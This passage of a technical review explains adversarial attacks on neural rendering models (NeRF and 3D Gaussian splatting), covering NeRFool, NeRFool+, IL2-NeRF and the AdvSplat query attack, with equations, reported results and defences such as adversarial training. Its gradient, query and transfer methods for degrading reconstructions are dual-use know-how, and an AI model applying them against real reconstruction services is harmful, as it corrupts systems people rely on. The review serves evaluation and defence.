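# Black-Box Attacks on Neural Rendering Models: What Has Been Shown and What Would Count as Real-World Evidence

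## How neural rendering works and where an attacker can interfere

Neural rendering is a family of computer graphics techniques that build a 3D model of a scene from photographs and use it to compute images from new viewpoints. The two best-known forms are neural radiance fields (NeRF), from 2020, and 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS), from 2023. Researchers have applied them to robot navigation, autonomous driving and virtual reality. The rendered images may go to a human viewer or directly to other software, such as a detector for cars and pedestrians.

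Attackers can make neural rendering models fail, as they can other machine-learning systems. An attacker might try to ruin the images, or to make the detector misread them while they still look normal to people. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of attack on benchmark scenes, but it is less clear how well they would work against a working service. Operators of commercial services normally keep the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) private, so an outsider has to attack without them. What outsiders can do also depends on which part of the system they can access.

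### Neural radiance fields

*NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) represents a scene as a function computed by a small neural network. The function takes a point in space **x** and a viewing direction **d**, and returns a colour **c** and a density σ, which measures how strongly the material at that point blocks light. The density depends only on the location, so all viewpoints share one geometry. The colour can also depend on the direction, so highlights can slide across a shiny surface as the viewer moves.

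To render an image, the software sends one ray through each pixel. The ray is the line **r**(t) = **o** + t**d**, where **o** is the centre of the camera and t is the distance travelled. The colour of the pixel is an integral along that line:

$$C(\mathbf{r}) = \int_{t_n}^{t_f} \mathbf{c}(t)\,\sigma(t)\,T(t)\,dt, \qquad T(t) = \exp\left(-\int_{t_n}^{t}\sigma(s)\,ds\right)$$

Here σ(t) is the density at the point **r**(t), and **c**(t) is the colour of that point seen along the direction **d**. The software considers only the part of the ray between the near limit t_n and the far limit t_f. The quantity σ(t)dt is the probability that a ray that has reached t stops within the next tiny interval dt. The transmittance, T(t), is the probability that the ray reaches t without hitting anything. The integral is therefore an expected colour, with each point weighted by the chance that the ray reaches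 it and stops there. Behind a solid wall T(t) is close to zero, so points there contribute almost nothing.

In practice the software replaces the integral with a sum. It cuts the ray into N equal bins, draws one random sample from each, and computes

$$\hat{C}(\mathbf{r}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i\,\alpha_i\,\mathbf{c}_i, \qquad \alpha_i = 1-\exp(-\sigma_i\delta_i), \qquad T_i = \prod_{j=1}^{i-1}(1-\alpha_j)$$

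where δ_i is the distance between neighbouring samples and α_i is the opacity of sample i, between 0 and 1. Suppose a ray meets a red sample of opacity 0.6 and then a blue one of opacity 0.5. Red gets a weight of 0.6. The remaining 0.4 passes on, blue takes half of it, and the last 0.2 goes to whatever is further back. The same arithmetic shows why false density is so harmful. A spurious haze of opacity 0.9 just in front of the camera leaves a tenth of the pixel's colour for the entire scene behind it.

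Fitting starts from an untrained network. The software renders rays from the positions where the real photographs were taken, compares the results with the true pixels, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to shrink the squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\mathbf{r}\in\mathcal{R}} \left\lVert \hat{C}(\mathbf{r}) - C(\mathbf{r}) \right\rVert_2^2$$

over a batch of rays 𝓡, 4,096 at a time in the original work. (The published version adds up this error for two networks, a coarse one that finds the occupied parts of each ray and a fine one that places extra samples there.) The loss contains no term for shape. Geometry emerges because putting matter in the right places is the way for one function to match many photographs at once. The fit took Mildenhall and colleagues one to two days per scene on a single graphics processor. It also needs the position and orientation of the camera for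 every photograph. For real scenes they got these from COLMAP, a program that estimates them from the photographs themselves, so an altered photograph can in principle disturb this step too.

Every operation between the weights and the pixel is differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change in the weights changes the pixel. Both fitting and the strongest attacks rely on this.

### 3D Gaussian splatting

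Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023), in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*, did away with the network. Their scene is a long list of Gaussians: soft blobs, most opaque at the centre and fading outwards. Each entry in the list holds a position, a covariance matrix that fixes the size, stretch and orientation of the blob, an opacity, and a set of spherical harmonic coefficients, which describe how the blob's colour varies with the viewing direction. To draw a picture, the software projects the blobs onto the image plane, sorts them by depth and blends them from front to back:

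$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{c}_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j=1}^{i-1}(1-\alpha_j)$$

This operation, alpha blending, is the same sum that NeRF uses, except that α_i is now the blob's stored opacity multiplied by the height of its projected Gaussian at that pixel. Rendering is much faster because the software takes no samples in empty space. On the standard Mip-NeRF 360 benchmark, Kerbl and colleagues rendered 134 frames per second after about 42 minutes of fitting. The best NeRF variant of the time reached similar quality but took 48 hours to fit and rendered 0.06 frames per second. However, the Gaussian model needed 734 megabytes of storage, compared with 8.6 for the NeRF variant.

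Fitting follows the same principle as before, with a loss that combines absolute pixel error and a measure of structural similarity. The number of blobs is not fixed, which matters for security. Every 100 iterations, the software deletes blobs that have become almost transparent and clones or splits others in regions it has not yet reproduced well. The scenes that Kerbl and colleagues tested ended with one to five million blobs. The photographs therefore determine how much memory and time the fit takes, as well as what the scene looks like. The finished file is also far easier to tamper with than a NeRF, because each blob has its own entry with a location, an opacity and a colour, whereas a single weight in a neural network corresponds to no particular place in the scene.

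### Fitting a scene or feeding photographs to a pretrained model

Both methods, as just described, produce a *per-scene model*, which the software fits from scratch to the photographs of one scene. For a *feed-forward reconstruction model*, developers instead train one network on a large collection of scenes. A user then supplies a few photographs of a new scene (the *source views*), the network produces a 3D representation in one pass, and the user renders it from other viewpoints (the *target views*).

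Generalizable NeRFs were an early feed-forward design. *NeRFool* (Fu, Yuan et al., 2023) describes how they usually work. An image encoder turns each source view into a grid of features. For every sample point on a ray, the software finds where that point would appear in each source view and passes the features there to the radiance field network, together with the point's location and the ray's direction. Feed-forward 3DGS models instead predict Gaussian blobs directly from the photographs. *AdvSplat* (Qiao, Lu et al., 2026) describes this as a mapping from N photographs of H × W pixels to H × W × N Gaussians, one per input pixel, so two photographs of 256 by 256 pixels would yield 131,072 Gaussians. Some of these models require camera positions as input, while others, such as NoPoSplat and AnySplat, do not. VGGT, a large transformer that recovers camera positions and scene geometry from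 photographs, is also a feed-forward model.

In a feed-forward model, the photographs are the input to a fixed function, as in an image classifier, so an attacker who holds the weights can compute in a single backward pass how each source pixel affects the render. In a per-scene model, the photographs are the training data, and a changed pixel affects the result only through thousands of fitting steps. Because the victim has not yet run those steps, the attacker has no weights to steal and must predict how the fit will turn out. The best the attacker can do is fit a private copy with the same or similar software and hope that the victim's fit turns out similar.

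NIST, the US standards agency, separates the two cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025). Evasion alters the inputs to a trained model, and poisoning alters the data a model learns from. The same edit to the same photograph can be either, depending on whether the victim runs a trained model on the photograph or trains a model with it.

The number of photographs also differs. The handheld captures that Mildenhall and colleagues used had 20 to 62 images per scene, while the feed-forward models in *AdvSplat* received two. If an attacker gets one bad image into a set of 60, the model still has 59 good ones, but with two source views it has only one.

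### Measuring the damage

Attack papers mostly report damage as a drop in PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which restates the mean squared error between two images on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is 10 log₁₀(MAX²/MSE), where MSE is the squared difference between corresponding pixel values, averaged over the image, and MAX is the largest value a pixel can take. With values from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 decibels (dB), and an MSE ten times smaller gives 30 dB. A higher PSNR is better, but even clean reconstructions are far from perfect. The original NeRF averaged 31.0 dB on eight synthetic objects and 26.5 dB on eight real scenes. A fall from 26 to 25 dB would be hard to notice, while a fall to 12 dB means the image is severely degraded.

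Two other measures usually accompany it. SSIM (structural similarity) compares local patterns of brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares the features that a pretrained neural network computes from each image, and lower values mean the images are more alike.

No single score is enough to judge a render, because the scores can disagree. On the eight real scenes in the NeRF paper, an older method called Local Light Field Fusion had a worse PSNR than NeRF (24.1 against 26.5 dB) but a better LPIPS (0.212 against 0.250). Scores can be even more misleading under attack. Qiao and colleagues noticed in one of their tests that a render that has collapsed to blank white may gain PSNR if the true scene is mostly pale. None of the three scores shows whether a detector still finds the car, so attacks on a downstream model are measured by their success rate,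 the share of test images or scenes on which the attack has its intended effect. This rate can't be interpreted without knowing the total number of images or scenes it is based on.

### Perturbations, the budget ε and projected gradient descent

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to cause a large error in the output. Random noise of the same strength usually has little effect. To keep the change inconspicuous, researchers set a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. With ε = 8/255, a pixel of brightness 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can take any value from 92 to 108.

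The budget ε sets a minimum PSNR for the altered photograph. If every pixel changes by the full 8/255, the mean squared error is (8/255)² ≈ 0.00098, and the photograph scores about 30.1 dB against the original. Doubling ε lowers that minimum by about six decibels. When a photograph at 30 dB produces a render at 10 dB, the reconstruction model has amplified the mean squared error a hundredfold. The purpose of the attack papers is to show how large this gap is.

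The standard way to find such a change is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017 for image classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the usual benchmark against which researchers test defences. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{x}\,\mathcal{L}(x^{t})\right)\right)$$

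In this formula x^t is the altered image after t steps, and 𝓛 is the error that the attacker wants to increase. The gradient ∇ₓ𝓛 gives the direction in which changing each pixel value increases the error. The sign function keeps only that direction, up or down, and the step size η sets how far each value moves. The projection Π_ε then moves any value that is more than ε from the original back to that limit. With η = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, a pixel value that always moves the same way reaches its limit after four steps and stays there, while others go back and forth as the gradient changes. Attackers often try several random starting points within the permitted range, because a single run can get stuck.

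For a classifier, 𝓛 measures how far the prediction is from the correct label. A reconstruction model has no labels, so the attacker maximises the image error instead, for instance the squared difference between the render and the correct image. The rest of the procedure is the same.

According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), PGD requires the adversary to know the model's structure and all its weights, which are needed to compute the gradient.

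### White-box, query and transfer attacks

A *white-box attack*, such as PGD, uses the weights and gradients of the model it attacks. A *black-box attack* uses neither, and there are two main ways to carry one out.

A *query attack* improves its input by repeatedly running the target and observing the outputs. The attacker might add a faint random pattern to a photograph and submit it, then subtract the same pattern from the original and submit that. If the first render is worse than the second, the pattern points roughly in a harmful direction. Averaging the results over many patterns gives an estimate of the gradient, which the PGD update can use because the attacker cannot compute the gradient itself. This takes many queries, since a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values and each query gives only one measurement of the error. The attacker therefore needs a service that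 allows a great many similar requests and returns renders (or, if the target is a detector, its labels or confidence scores).

In a *transfer attack*, the attacker computes the perturbation on a *surrogate*, a model the attacker possesses, and then uses it on a different model. The attack may need no queries, but it works only if the two models share weaknesses, and the only way to find out is to try it. Confusingly, Fu and colleagues also use "transfer" to describe a perturbation computed for one target view that damages another target view of the same model. Their experiment is a white-box attack because the attacker holds the weights throughout.

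NIST defines these terms more strictly. Its white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and its black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none. Grey-box attacks cover the wide range in between. An attacker who knows that a service runs a particular published architecture but lacks the weights is grey-box under NIST's definitions, but black-box if the test is access to weights and gradients. Readers of a paper that describes an attack as "black-box" should check which definition it uses.

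### Which link is the black box?

The definitions above all refer to "the model attacked", and neural rendering systems often contain more than one. They form a chain:

physical scene → camera → reconstruction model → rendered image → downstream model

The downstream model is a classifier or detector that runs on the rendered images. Some systems have no downstream model, and a person views the images instead. An attacker can have only black-box access to one part of this chain but complete control of another.

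An attack can be black-box towards a detector or classifier even when the attacker fully controls the scene or the renderer. Someone who overwrites a 3DGS scene file to make a detector miss a vehicle may have no access to the detector, but they set the position, opacity and colour of every Gaussian blob in the scene, which is more control than any set of doctored photographs gives. Someone who builds a NeRF of an object, alters it, and submits renders to an image classifier until the classifier errs also has only black-box access to the classifier, but can change anything in the renderer. A third attacker can only upload photographs to a reconstruction service and look at what comes back. All three attacks can accurately be called black-box, but only the third shows what an outsider can do to a reconstruction model.

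An assessment of any attack therefore has to name the model under attack, the links that the attacker controls, and the links that the change must pass through before it takes effect. The chain offers an attacker these points of entry:

| Point of entry | What the attacker must be able to do | What the attacker can do without | What lies between the change and its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical scene | Place or alter an object where the victim will photograph it | Access to any file or model on the victim's side | Camera, lighting, the victim's choice of viewpoints, reconstruction, rendering |
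| Photographs for a per-scene model | Get altered image files into the set that the victim will use | The fitted model, which does not exist yet | Estimation of camera positions, the whole fitting process, any untouched photographs |
| Photographs for a feed-forward model | Supply some or all of the source views | Any ability to change the model's weights | Resizing or compression on the way, the forward pass, the choice of target views |
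| Scene file | Overwrite a stored scene, or get the victim to load the attacker's version | The original photographs and the reconstruction model | Rendering, the choice of target views, the downstream model if there is one |

The table lists the minimum access an attacker needs. An attacker who also has the reconstruction model's weights, or can query the model, can choose a far more effective change.

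Most published attacks alter the source photographs, and researchers have given reasons to think this is realistic. Fu and colleagues observe that photographs of a place such as a tourist attraction often come from the internet or third-party suppliers. Qiao and colleagues imagine an attacker who refines altered photographs by querying a feed-forward model, then uploads them for others to download and use in reconstructions. Both scenarios are plausible but assume a good deal. In each paper the attacker perturbs every source view, so the victim would have to take the full set from the attacker, add no pictures from elsewhere and, in the simplest version, use the files unchanged. A website that shrinks or recompresses uploads changes the pixel values on which the perturbation depends.

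To alter the scene file, an attacker needs a different kind of access, closer to that of ordinary computer crime or a poisoned download. Of the capabilities NIST lists, this is closest to model control, because the file of a per-scene model is the model itself. Changing the physical scene requires no digital access, which makes it attractive in principle, but the attacker loses exact control over pixel values because someone else takes the pictures.

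### The renderer as target and the renderer as tool

Some work that resembles attacks on neural renderers instead targets ordinary classifiers. A NeRF is useful for this because it can produce realistic images of an object from any angle. Fu and colleagues single out ViewFool, published by Yinpeng Dong and colleagues in 2022, which uses a NeRF to search for camera angles from which the rendered image of an object fools a classifier. The NeRF works as intended. Researchers can also use a differentiable renderer in a similar way to design a texture or shape for an object they plan to manufacture.

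An attack on neural rendering, as opposed to one that only uses it as a tool, requires a victim who runs a neural renderer. If a self-driving car's detector fails on a printed object designed with a NeRF, the finding concerns the detector, and it would stand even if the object had been designed with conventional graphics software. If the victim reconstructs a scene from altered photographs and the result is unusable, the finding concerns neural rendering. One borderline case is a tampered 3D model that fools a classifier on the attacker's own computer. This becomes an attack on a rendering system only once a victim loads the file and runs a classifier on the rendered output, so a paper that claims such an attack has to explain how the file would reach the victim.

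## NeRFool and IL2-NeRF: attacks with full access, and the problem of unseen viewpoints

NeRFool, which Fu and colleagues presented at ICML in 2023, was the first published attack on generalizable NeRFs. The attacker has the reconstruction model's weights and can edit every source view. Few outsiders would have that much access, but the results are still a useful baseline for comparing weaker attackers, because they show how badly a reconstruction can fail when the attacker knows everything about the model.

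### How the attack works

The attacker picks a target view. The model then selects its source views by its usual rule, which for two of the three models in the study means the photographs taken nearest to the target. The attacker adds a perturbation δ_i to each selected photograph, changing no pixel value by more than ε, and seeks the set of perturbations that makes the render at the target view as wrong as possible.

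To measure how wrong a render is, the attacker needs something to compare it with. Usually no real photograph exists from the target position, since people use these models to see views that nobody photographed. Fu and colleagues get around this by running the model on the unaltered photographs and treating its render as the correct answer, which they call the pseudo ground truth. The attack then solves

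$$\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \sum_{\mathbf{r}\in\mathcal{R}_{tar}} \left\lVert \hat{C}(\mathbf{r}, f^{adv}) - \hat{C}(\mathbf{r}, f^{clean}) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here 𝓡_tar is a set of rays from the target view, and f^clean and f^adv are the radiance fields that the same model produces from the clean and the altered photographs. The norm ‖δ_i‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value in photograph i.

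The search starts from random noise between −ε and ε. Without this noise, the two renders would be identical and the gradient of their squared difference would be zero. At each step the software renders the rays and traces the error back through the blending along each ray, the radiance field network and the image encoder to the pixels of the source photographs. It then updates the pixels as PGD does, but uses an optimiser called Adam to compute the steps. Adam scales each step using a running average of past gradients, while PGD uses only the sign of the current gradient. The paper gives 500 steps per attack, but the commands in the public code set 1,000.

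### How far the renders fall

Fu and colleagues attacked the published versions of three generalizable NeRFs. IBRNet predicts how to blend pixels from the source views, MVSNeRF first builds an explicit estimate of the scene's geometry, and GNT relies heavily on transformer layers. They tested the attacks on scenes from three standard collections: LLFF (eight real scenes, photographed from roughly one side), NeRF Synthetic (eight computer-generated objects) and DeepVoxels (three matte objects).

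With four source views and ε = 8/255, the average PSNR of IBRNet on LLFF fell from 23.73 to 13.30 dB, which corresponds to about eleven times the squared error. A source photograph altered within this budget still scores at least 30.1 dB against its original, so the squared error in the render is nearly fifty times the largest error the attacker could have put into the source views. Larger budgets lowered the PSNR only a little further, to 11.99 dB at ε = 16/255 and 11.51 dB at 32/255. The PSNR fell more on the other two collections, from 28.78 to 12.57 dB on NeRF Synthetic and from 32.90 to 12.91 dB on DeepVoxels, mainly because the clean renders were better to begin with.

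Increasing the number of source views from four to ten raised the clean score on LLFF to 25.13 dB but lowered the attacked score to 12.86 dB. With ten views, the squared error under attack was about seventeen times the clean squared error. Fu and colleagues attribute the lower attacked score to the number of pixels. Ten photographs contain two and a half times as many adjustable values as four, each with its own allowance of ±ε, and the model uses features from all the photographs at every point on a ray. Each added photograph therefore gives a digital attacker who can edit every input more values to change.

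That conclusion needs qualifying. Although PSNR fell, the other two scores for the attacked renders improved (SSIM from 0.53 to 0.60 and LPIPS from 0.45 to 0.39). On NeRF Synthetic, attacked PSNR was better with six source views than with four (14.58 against 12.57 dB), and it fell below both values only with ten. More importantly, the attacker in these tests alters all the photographs. An attacker who controls only one photograph in ten gains no extra pixels to alter and must overcome nine unaltered photographs, so the extra views may well protect against that attacker.

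All three models failed badly, but their ranking also depends on the score. At ε = 8/255, GNT's PSNR fell from 23.66 to 14.28 dB, while MVSNeRF's fell only from 23.24 to 16.57 dB. Fu and colleagues conclude that MVSNeRF is the most robust of the three and credit its accurate geometry. But under attack MVSNeRF had the worst SSIM (0.36, against 0.53 for IBRNet and 0.50 for GNT) and the worst LPIPS (0.57, against 0.45 and 0.36). One plausible explanation is that its renders kept roughly the right brightness in each region but lost their detail.

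Adapting the model to the scene did not help against the attack either. Users can continue training a generalizable NeRF on photographs of one scene. In the test, this raised IBRNet's clean PSNR on all four scenes but lowered its PSNR under attack on all four. On the "flower" scene, the clean score rose from 25.93 to 27.13 dB, while the attacked score fell from 15.10 to 12.29 dB. Fu and colleagues suspect overfitting, which also makes image classifiers more vulnerable to attack.

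### Density does more damage than colour, at least in IBRNet

A bad render could come from errors in the density or in the colour. To separate them, Fu and colleagues ran the model once on clean photographs and once on altered ones. They then rendered images using the densities from the altered photographs with the colours from the clean ones, and then did the reverse.

For IBRNet the difference was large. Averaged over seven of the LLFF scenes, the clean PSNR was 24.4 dB. Corrupted colours alone brought it down to 23.1 dB, corrupted densities alone to 15.6 dB, and both together to 13.1 dB. (These averages leave out the scene "leaves", where the printed score with corrupted colours is four decibels above the clean score and repeats the figure for the neighbouring scene, so it is probably a misprint.)

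The blending formula helps explain the result. A wrong colour at one sample affects the pixel only in proportion to that sample's weight, whereas a wrong density also changes the weights of all the samples behind it. An attacker also has little room to change colours in IBRNet, which computes a point's colour as a weighted blend of the source-view pixels onto which the point projects. If those pixels are all a similar shade of green, the blend is green whatever the weights are, and the attacker can shift each pixel by at most ε.

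The advantage of corrupting density nearly disappears with MVSNeRF, which predicts colours directly. Corrupting density and corrupting colour each did more damage on four of the eight scenes, with an average difference of about half a decibel. According to Fu and colleagues, density matters more when the objects in a scene lie at very different depths. Their examples are an indoor room, where corrupting density did more harm, and a model fortress on a table, where corrupting colour did. The pattern is plausible, but two scenes are weak evidence for it.

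Park, Cheng and colleagues (2024) later relied on the stronger version of the finding in *Towards Degradation-Robust Reconstruction in Generalizable NeRF*, citing NeRFool for the claim that depth errors are the leading cause of lost accuracy. They therefore built a module that estimates the depth of each source view and uses it to align neighbouring photographs before the model extracts features from them. They mainly address ordinary blur and noise.

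### Why a perturbation fails at another viewpoint

All the results so far assume that the attacker knows where the victim will look. In practice, the user of a 3D reconstruction moves the camera around, and the attacker can't control where it goes. Fu and colleagues tested this by computing a perturbation for one target view near the centre of each LLFF scene and then rendering the scene from other positions. The average PSNR was 23.36 dB with IBRNet, only 0.37 dB below the clean score, and 21.92 dB with GNT, a drop of 1.74 dB. The attack lost almost all its effect at these positions, even though the attacker had complete knowledge of the victim's model and weights.

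Fu and colleagues explain this by noting that the rays from one view reach only a limited set of points in the scene. The model estimates the density at each point on a ray from a combination of features, one from each source view. For a single target view, the attacker can tune exactly the combinations that its rays will use. The rays of a second camera pass through points that were not part of the optimisation, where the model combines features in ways the attacker never tuned.

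Even when the attack does create false matter in a consistent place, it may miss the second camera. A patch of haze just in front of one camera covers its whole image, but another camera may have it at the edge of the frame or behind it. And an attacker who wants to spoil many views at once has to compromise, because every source pixel can take only one value and the change that does most harm to one view may do nothing to the next. (A printed object is under a tighter form of the same constraint, since one physical surface has to work for every camera.)

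These attacks are also harder in practice because IBRNet and GNT normally choose the nearest photographs for each target view. As the user moves, the model may switch to photographs that the attacker never altered, so the attacker would have to alter the whole collection.

### NeRFool+: optimising over many viewpoints

Fu and colleagues' answer was a second attack, NeRFool+, which optimises one set of perturbations for many target views. At every step the software picks two known camera positions at random and creates a new one between them. With camera positions **T**₁ and **T**₂ and a random α between 0 and 1, the new position is

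$$\mathbf{T}_{new} = \alpha\,\mathbf{T}_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{T}_2$$

The attack interpolates the camera orientations with a standard method for blending rotations smoothly. The model then uses the clean photographs to render the scene from this new viewpoint, and the attack takes one step against that render as the pseudo ground truth. Over hundreds of steps, the rays cover much more of the scene. Interpolation also keeps the viewpoints plausible, so the attacker doesn't have to define the boundaries of a new scene.

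The second change in NeRFool+ uses the density result by also trying to make the model's depth estimates wrong. The depth of a pixel is the expected distance at which its ray stops, computed by replacing the colour in the rendering integral with the distance t. The attacker gets a reference depth by running a separate pretrained depth-estimation network on the clean render, then maximises the squared difference between the model's depth and this reference along with the colour error.

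The table gives average PSNR in decibels over the eight LLFF scenes, with four source views and ε = 8/255.

| Model | Clean | Attacked at the chosen view | Same perturbation at other views | NeRFool+ across views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBRNet | 23.7 | 13.3 | 23.4 | 13.7 |
| GNT | 23.7 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 14.2 |
| MVSNeRF | 23.2 | 16.6 | not tested | 16.1 |

On these figures, NeRFool+ does about as much damage across many views as the original attack did at one. The largest fall at ε = 16/255 was 17.26 dB, for GNT on the fortress scene. However, the last column is not quite comparable with the others. For NeRFool+, Fu and colleagues used one fixed set of source views for every target, whereas in the earlier experiment the model chose the nearest ones each time. The fixed views are further from the targets on average, which would lower the score even without an attack. The clean scores they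 print beside the NeRFool+ results are the same as in the earlier experiment, so an unknown part of the fall comes from the poorer choice of source views. This probably does not account for most of a ten-decibel drop, but it could explain why NeRFool+ appears to do better than the original attack on two of the three models despite having a harder task.

Views at the edge of the sampled region were still harder to degrade than views inside it, because interpolated cameras rarely sample the points along their rays. The depth term helped at these outer views, adding 1.92 dB of damage on the "fern" scene.

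### Training the model against the attack

A developer can use the same perturbations as a defence. In adversarial training, the software alters the source views to increase the error, then adjusts the model's weights to reduce it, and repeats. Fu and colleagues first did this while pretraining GNT, with a single attack step per round and ε = 8/255. Across four LLFF scenes, the average PSNR under attack rose from 15.1 to 22.0 dB, but PSNR on clean photographs fell by between 0.40 and 2.18 dB.

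Adversarial training on the photographs of one scene worked even better. After ordinary fine-tuning, IBRNet averaged 26.0 dB on clean photographs and 12.6 dB under attack. After adversarial fine-tuning, it averaged 25.7 and 25.4 dB, so the attack had almost no effect. GNT's average under attack rose from 12.4 to 26.9 dB, and its clean scores also improved on seven of the eight scenes. Fu and colleagues write that all eight improved, but in their results "room" fell from 33.56 to 32.73 dB. They suggest that the perturbations act as extra training data and reduce overfitting.

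This is encouraging for developers, though it covers only one attack, at the budget used in training. The better defence requires fine-tuning on trustworthy photographs of the scene, and the most likely victims, those who downloaded the whole set from an attacker, have none. Fine-tuning on every scene also gives up much of the speed for which people choose a feed-forward model. Adversarial pretraining avoids both problems, and with it GNT scored about 2.5 decibels lower under attack than on clean photographs.

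### IL2-NeRF and a different budget

The next attack, IL2-NeRF, also assumed full access but measured the perturbation differently. Meng, Manicke and colleagues (2025) presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in *Advancing Adversarial Robustness in GNeRFs*. They describe both IL2-NeRF and NeRFool as white-box because each needs the model's loss and the camera positions. IL2-NeRF follows the version of NeRFool that targets a single view.

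NeRFool limits the change to each pixel value separately. An L2 budget limits the total change:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2} \le \epsilon$$

where j runs over all the pixel values in a photograph. An attacker can spend this budget on a few large changes or spread it thinly. Meng and colleagues argue that it leads to smoother perturbations that look more like natural camera noise.

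The same ε allows very different amounts of change under the two rules. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. If every value changes by 8 brightness levels, the L2 norm is 8 times the square root of 196,608, or about 3,550. An L2 limit of 8 is tiny by comparison, so IL2-NeRF's weak effect at that setting is unsurprising. On IBRNet and LLFF, it left the average PSNR at 21.92 dB, against 12.61 dB for NeRFool at its own ε = 8. IL2-NeRF lowered the average PSNR to 15.93 dB at ε = 64, 13.95 dB at 128 and 12.23 dB at 256, the first setting at which it beat NeRFool on average. On GNT, IL2-NeRF at ε = 256 reached 12.47 dB, against NeRFool's 13.87 dB.

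Meng and colleagues conclude from this that L2 attacks can surpass the earlier kind. That conclusion depends on how large the perturbations were at ε = 256, which the published algorithm leaves unclear. A true L2 limit of 256 levels would allow an average change of about 0.6 levels per pixel value in the photograph above, and it would be remarkable for such small changes to do so much damage. But the algorithm as printed draws its starting noise for each pixel value from −ε to ε and later clips each value to the same range. That is a per-pixel limit, as in NeRFool, and at ε = 256 it would hardly restrict anything, because pixel values only run from 0 to 255. The L2 distances that Meng and colleagues tabulate are between the true images and the renders, so they measure the damage, not the size of the perturbations. Until someone reports that size, we can't tell from this comparison which attack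 is stronger.

The paper is more useful for its independent rerun of NeRFool and its test of which errors the attacker should maximise. In the rerun, with 1,000 steps, Meng and colleagues got a PSNR of 12.61 dB for IBRNet, where Fu and colleagues had 13.30 dB, and 13.87 dB for GNT, where Fu and colleagues had 14.28 dB. A second group has therefore confirmed the white-box result on two of the models. Meng, Manicke and colleagues report the test of errors in *Supplementary Material for Advancing Adversarial Robustness in GNeRFs* (2025). Their main results used only colour errors. Adding density and depth terms at ε = 256 made the attack much weaker, raising the PSNR from 12.23 to 20.30 dB. A different mix that emphasised differences and smoothness in depth gave 18.17 dB.

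This seems to conflict with NeRFool+, where a depth term helped. The two experiments differ in several ways, including how each attack turns a gradient into a step and how many views it targets. Scale may also explain the difference. If the depth errors are numerically much larger than the colour errors, they will dominate the direction of each step, and the attacker will use the budget on depth changes that barely show in the image. Corrupted density can do great damage, but targeting density directly doesn't necessarily produce the damaging changes. The ordinary colour error already sends gradients through the density at every sample.

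### What an attacker without gradients would lack

Neither paper tests whether perturbations computed on one model work against another. Both groups computed each perturbation on the network they then attacked, and Fu and colleagues' experiment on "transferred" perturbations changes only the viewpoint. Meng and colleagues leave black-box attacks to future work. The drop from 23.7 to 13.3 dB is therefore not evidence of how a service whose weights are private would perform under attack.

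An outsider could still carry out part of NeRFool. If a service accepts photographs and returns renders, the attacker can submit the clean photographs and use the renders as pseudo ground truth, as Fu and colleagues did. If the service lets users choose the viewpoint, the attacker can repeat this for many viewpoints. The depth term of NeRFool+ would be harder to reproduce, because it uses the model's internal depth values, which are not available from a service that returns only images.

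An attacker without full access mainly loses the gradient, which NeRFool computes at each of its hundreds of steps. Four colour photographs of 256 by 256 pixels contain 786,432 values. Measuring the effect of each value with a separate query would take that many queries for a single step, and nearly 400 million for 500 steps. Estimating the gradient from random patterns takes far fewer queries but is much noisier. The attacker could instead compute the perturbation on another model, but Qiao and colleagues report that an attack made on one feed-forward 3DGS model barely affects another. The attacker therefore has to search far fewer directions than there are pixel values, or find a surrogate that shares the target model's weaknesses.

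## AdvSplat and MVAP-G: attacking a reconstruction model through queries or from another model

AdvSplat, which Qiao and colleagues released in March 2026, is a pair of query attacks on feed-forward 3DGS models. The attacker submits two photographs, gets renders back, and knows nothing about the weights. The study also tests whether a perturbation computed on one model works on another.

### Estimating a gradient from pairs of renders

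The attacker first needs a way to score each attempt. Qiao and colleagues render the scene from the positions of the source photographs and measure how far each render is from the photograph taken there:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(I, I^{r}) + \lambda\,\text{LPIPS}(I, I^{r})$$

Here I is the submitted photograph, I^r is the render from the same position, and λ is 0.05. A good reconstruction closely reproduces its source views, so a large error means the reconstructed scene is flawed. Unlike NeRFool, this attack needs no pseudo ground truth.

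The first variant uses paired random probes: the attacker submits the photographs once with a faint random pattern **u** added and once with it subtracted. After M such pairs, the estimate of the gradient is

$$\hat{\mathbf{g}} = \frac{1}{2M\sigma}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[\mathcal{L}(x_m^{+}) - \mathcal{L}(x_m^{-})\right]\mathbf{u}_m$$

where x_m⁺ and x_m⁻ are the photographs with the pattern added and subtracted, and σ sets the size of the probe. Suppose the error is 0.012 with a pattern added and 0.010 with it subtracted. The difference is positive, so the estimate moves towards that pattern. If the two errors were the other way round, it would move away. For small σ the difference is close to 2σ(**g**·**u**), where **g** is the true gradient. Each pair therefore contributes about (**g**·**u**)**u**, and the average of that quantity over many Gaussian patterns is **g** itself.

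With only a few patterns the estimate is poor. Two colour photographs of 256 by 256 pixels have 393,216 values, and 40 random directions capture on average 40/393,216, or about 0.01 per cent, of the squared length of the gradient. Qiao and colleagues therefore restrict the patterns to coarse changes. The software cuts each photograph into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites a block as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. For a block B the weights are

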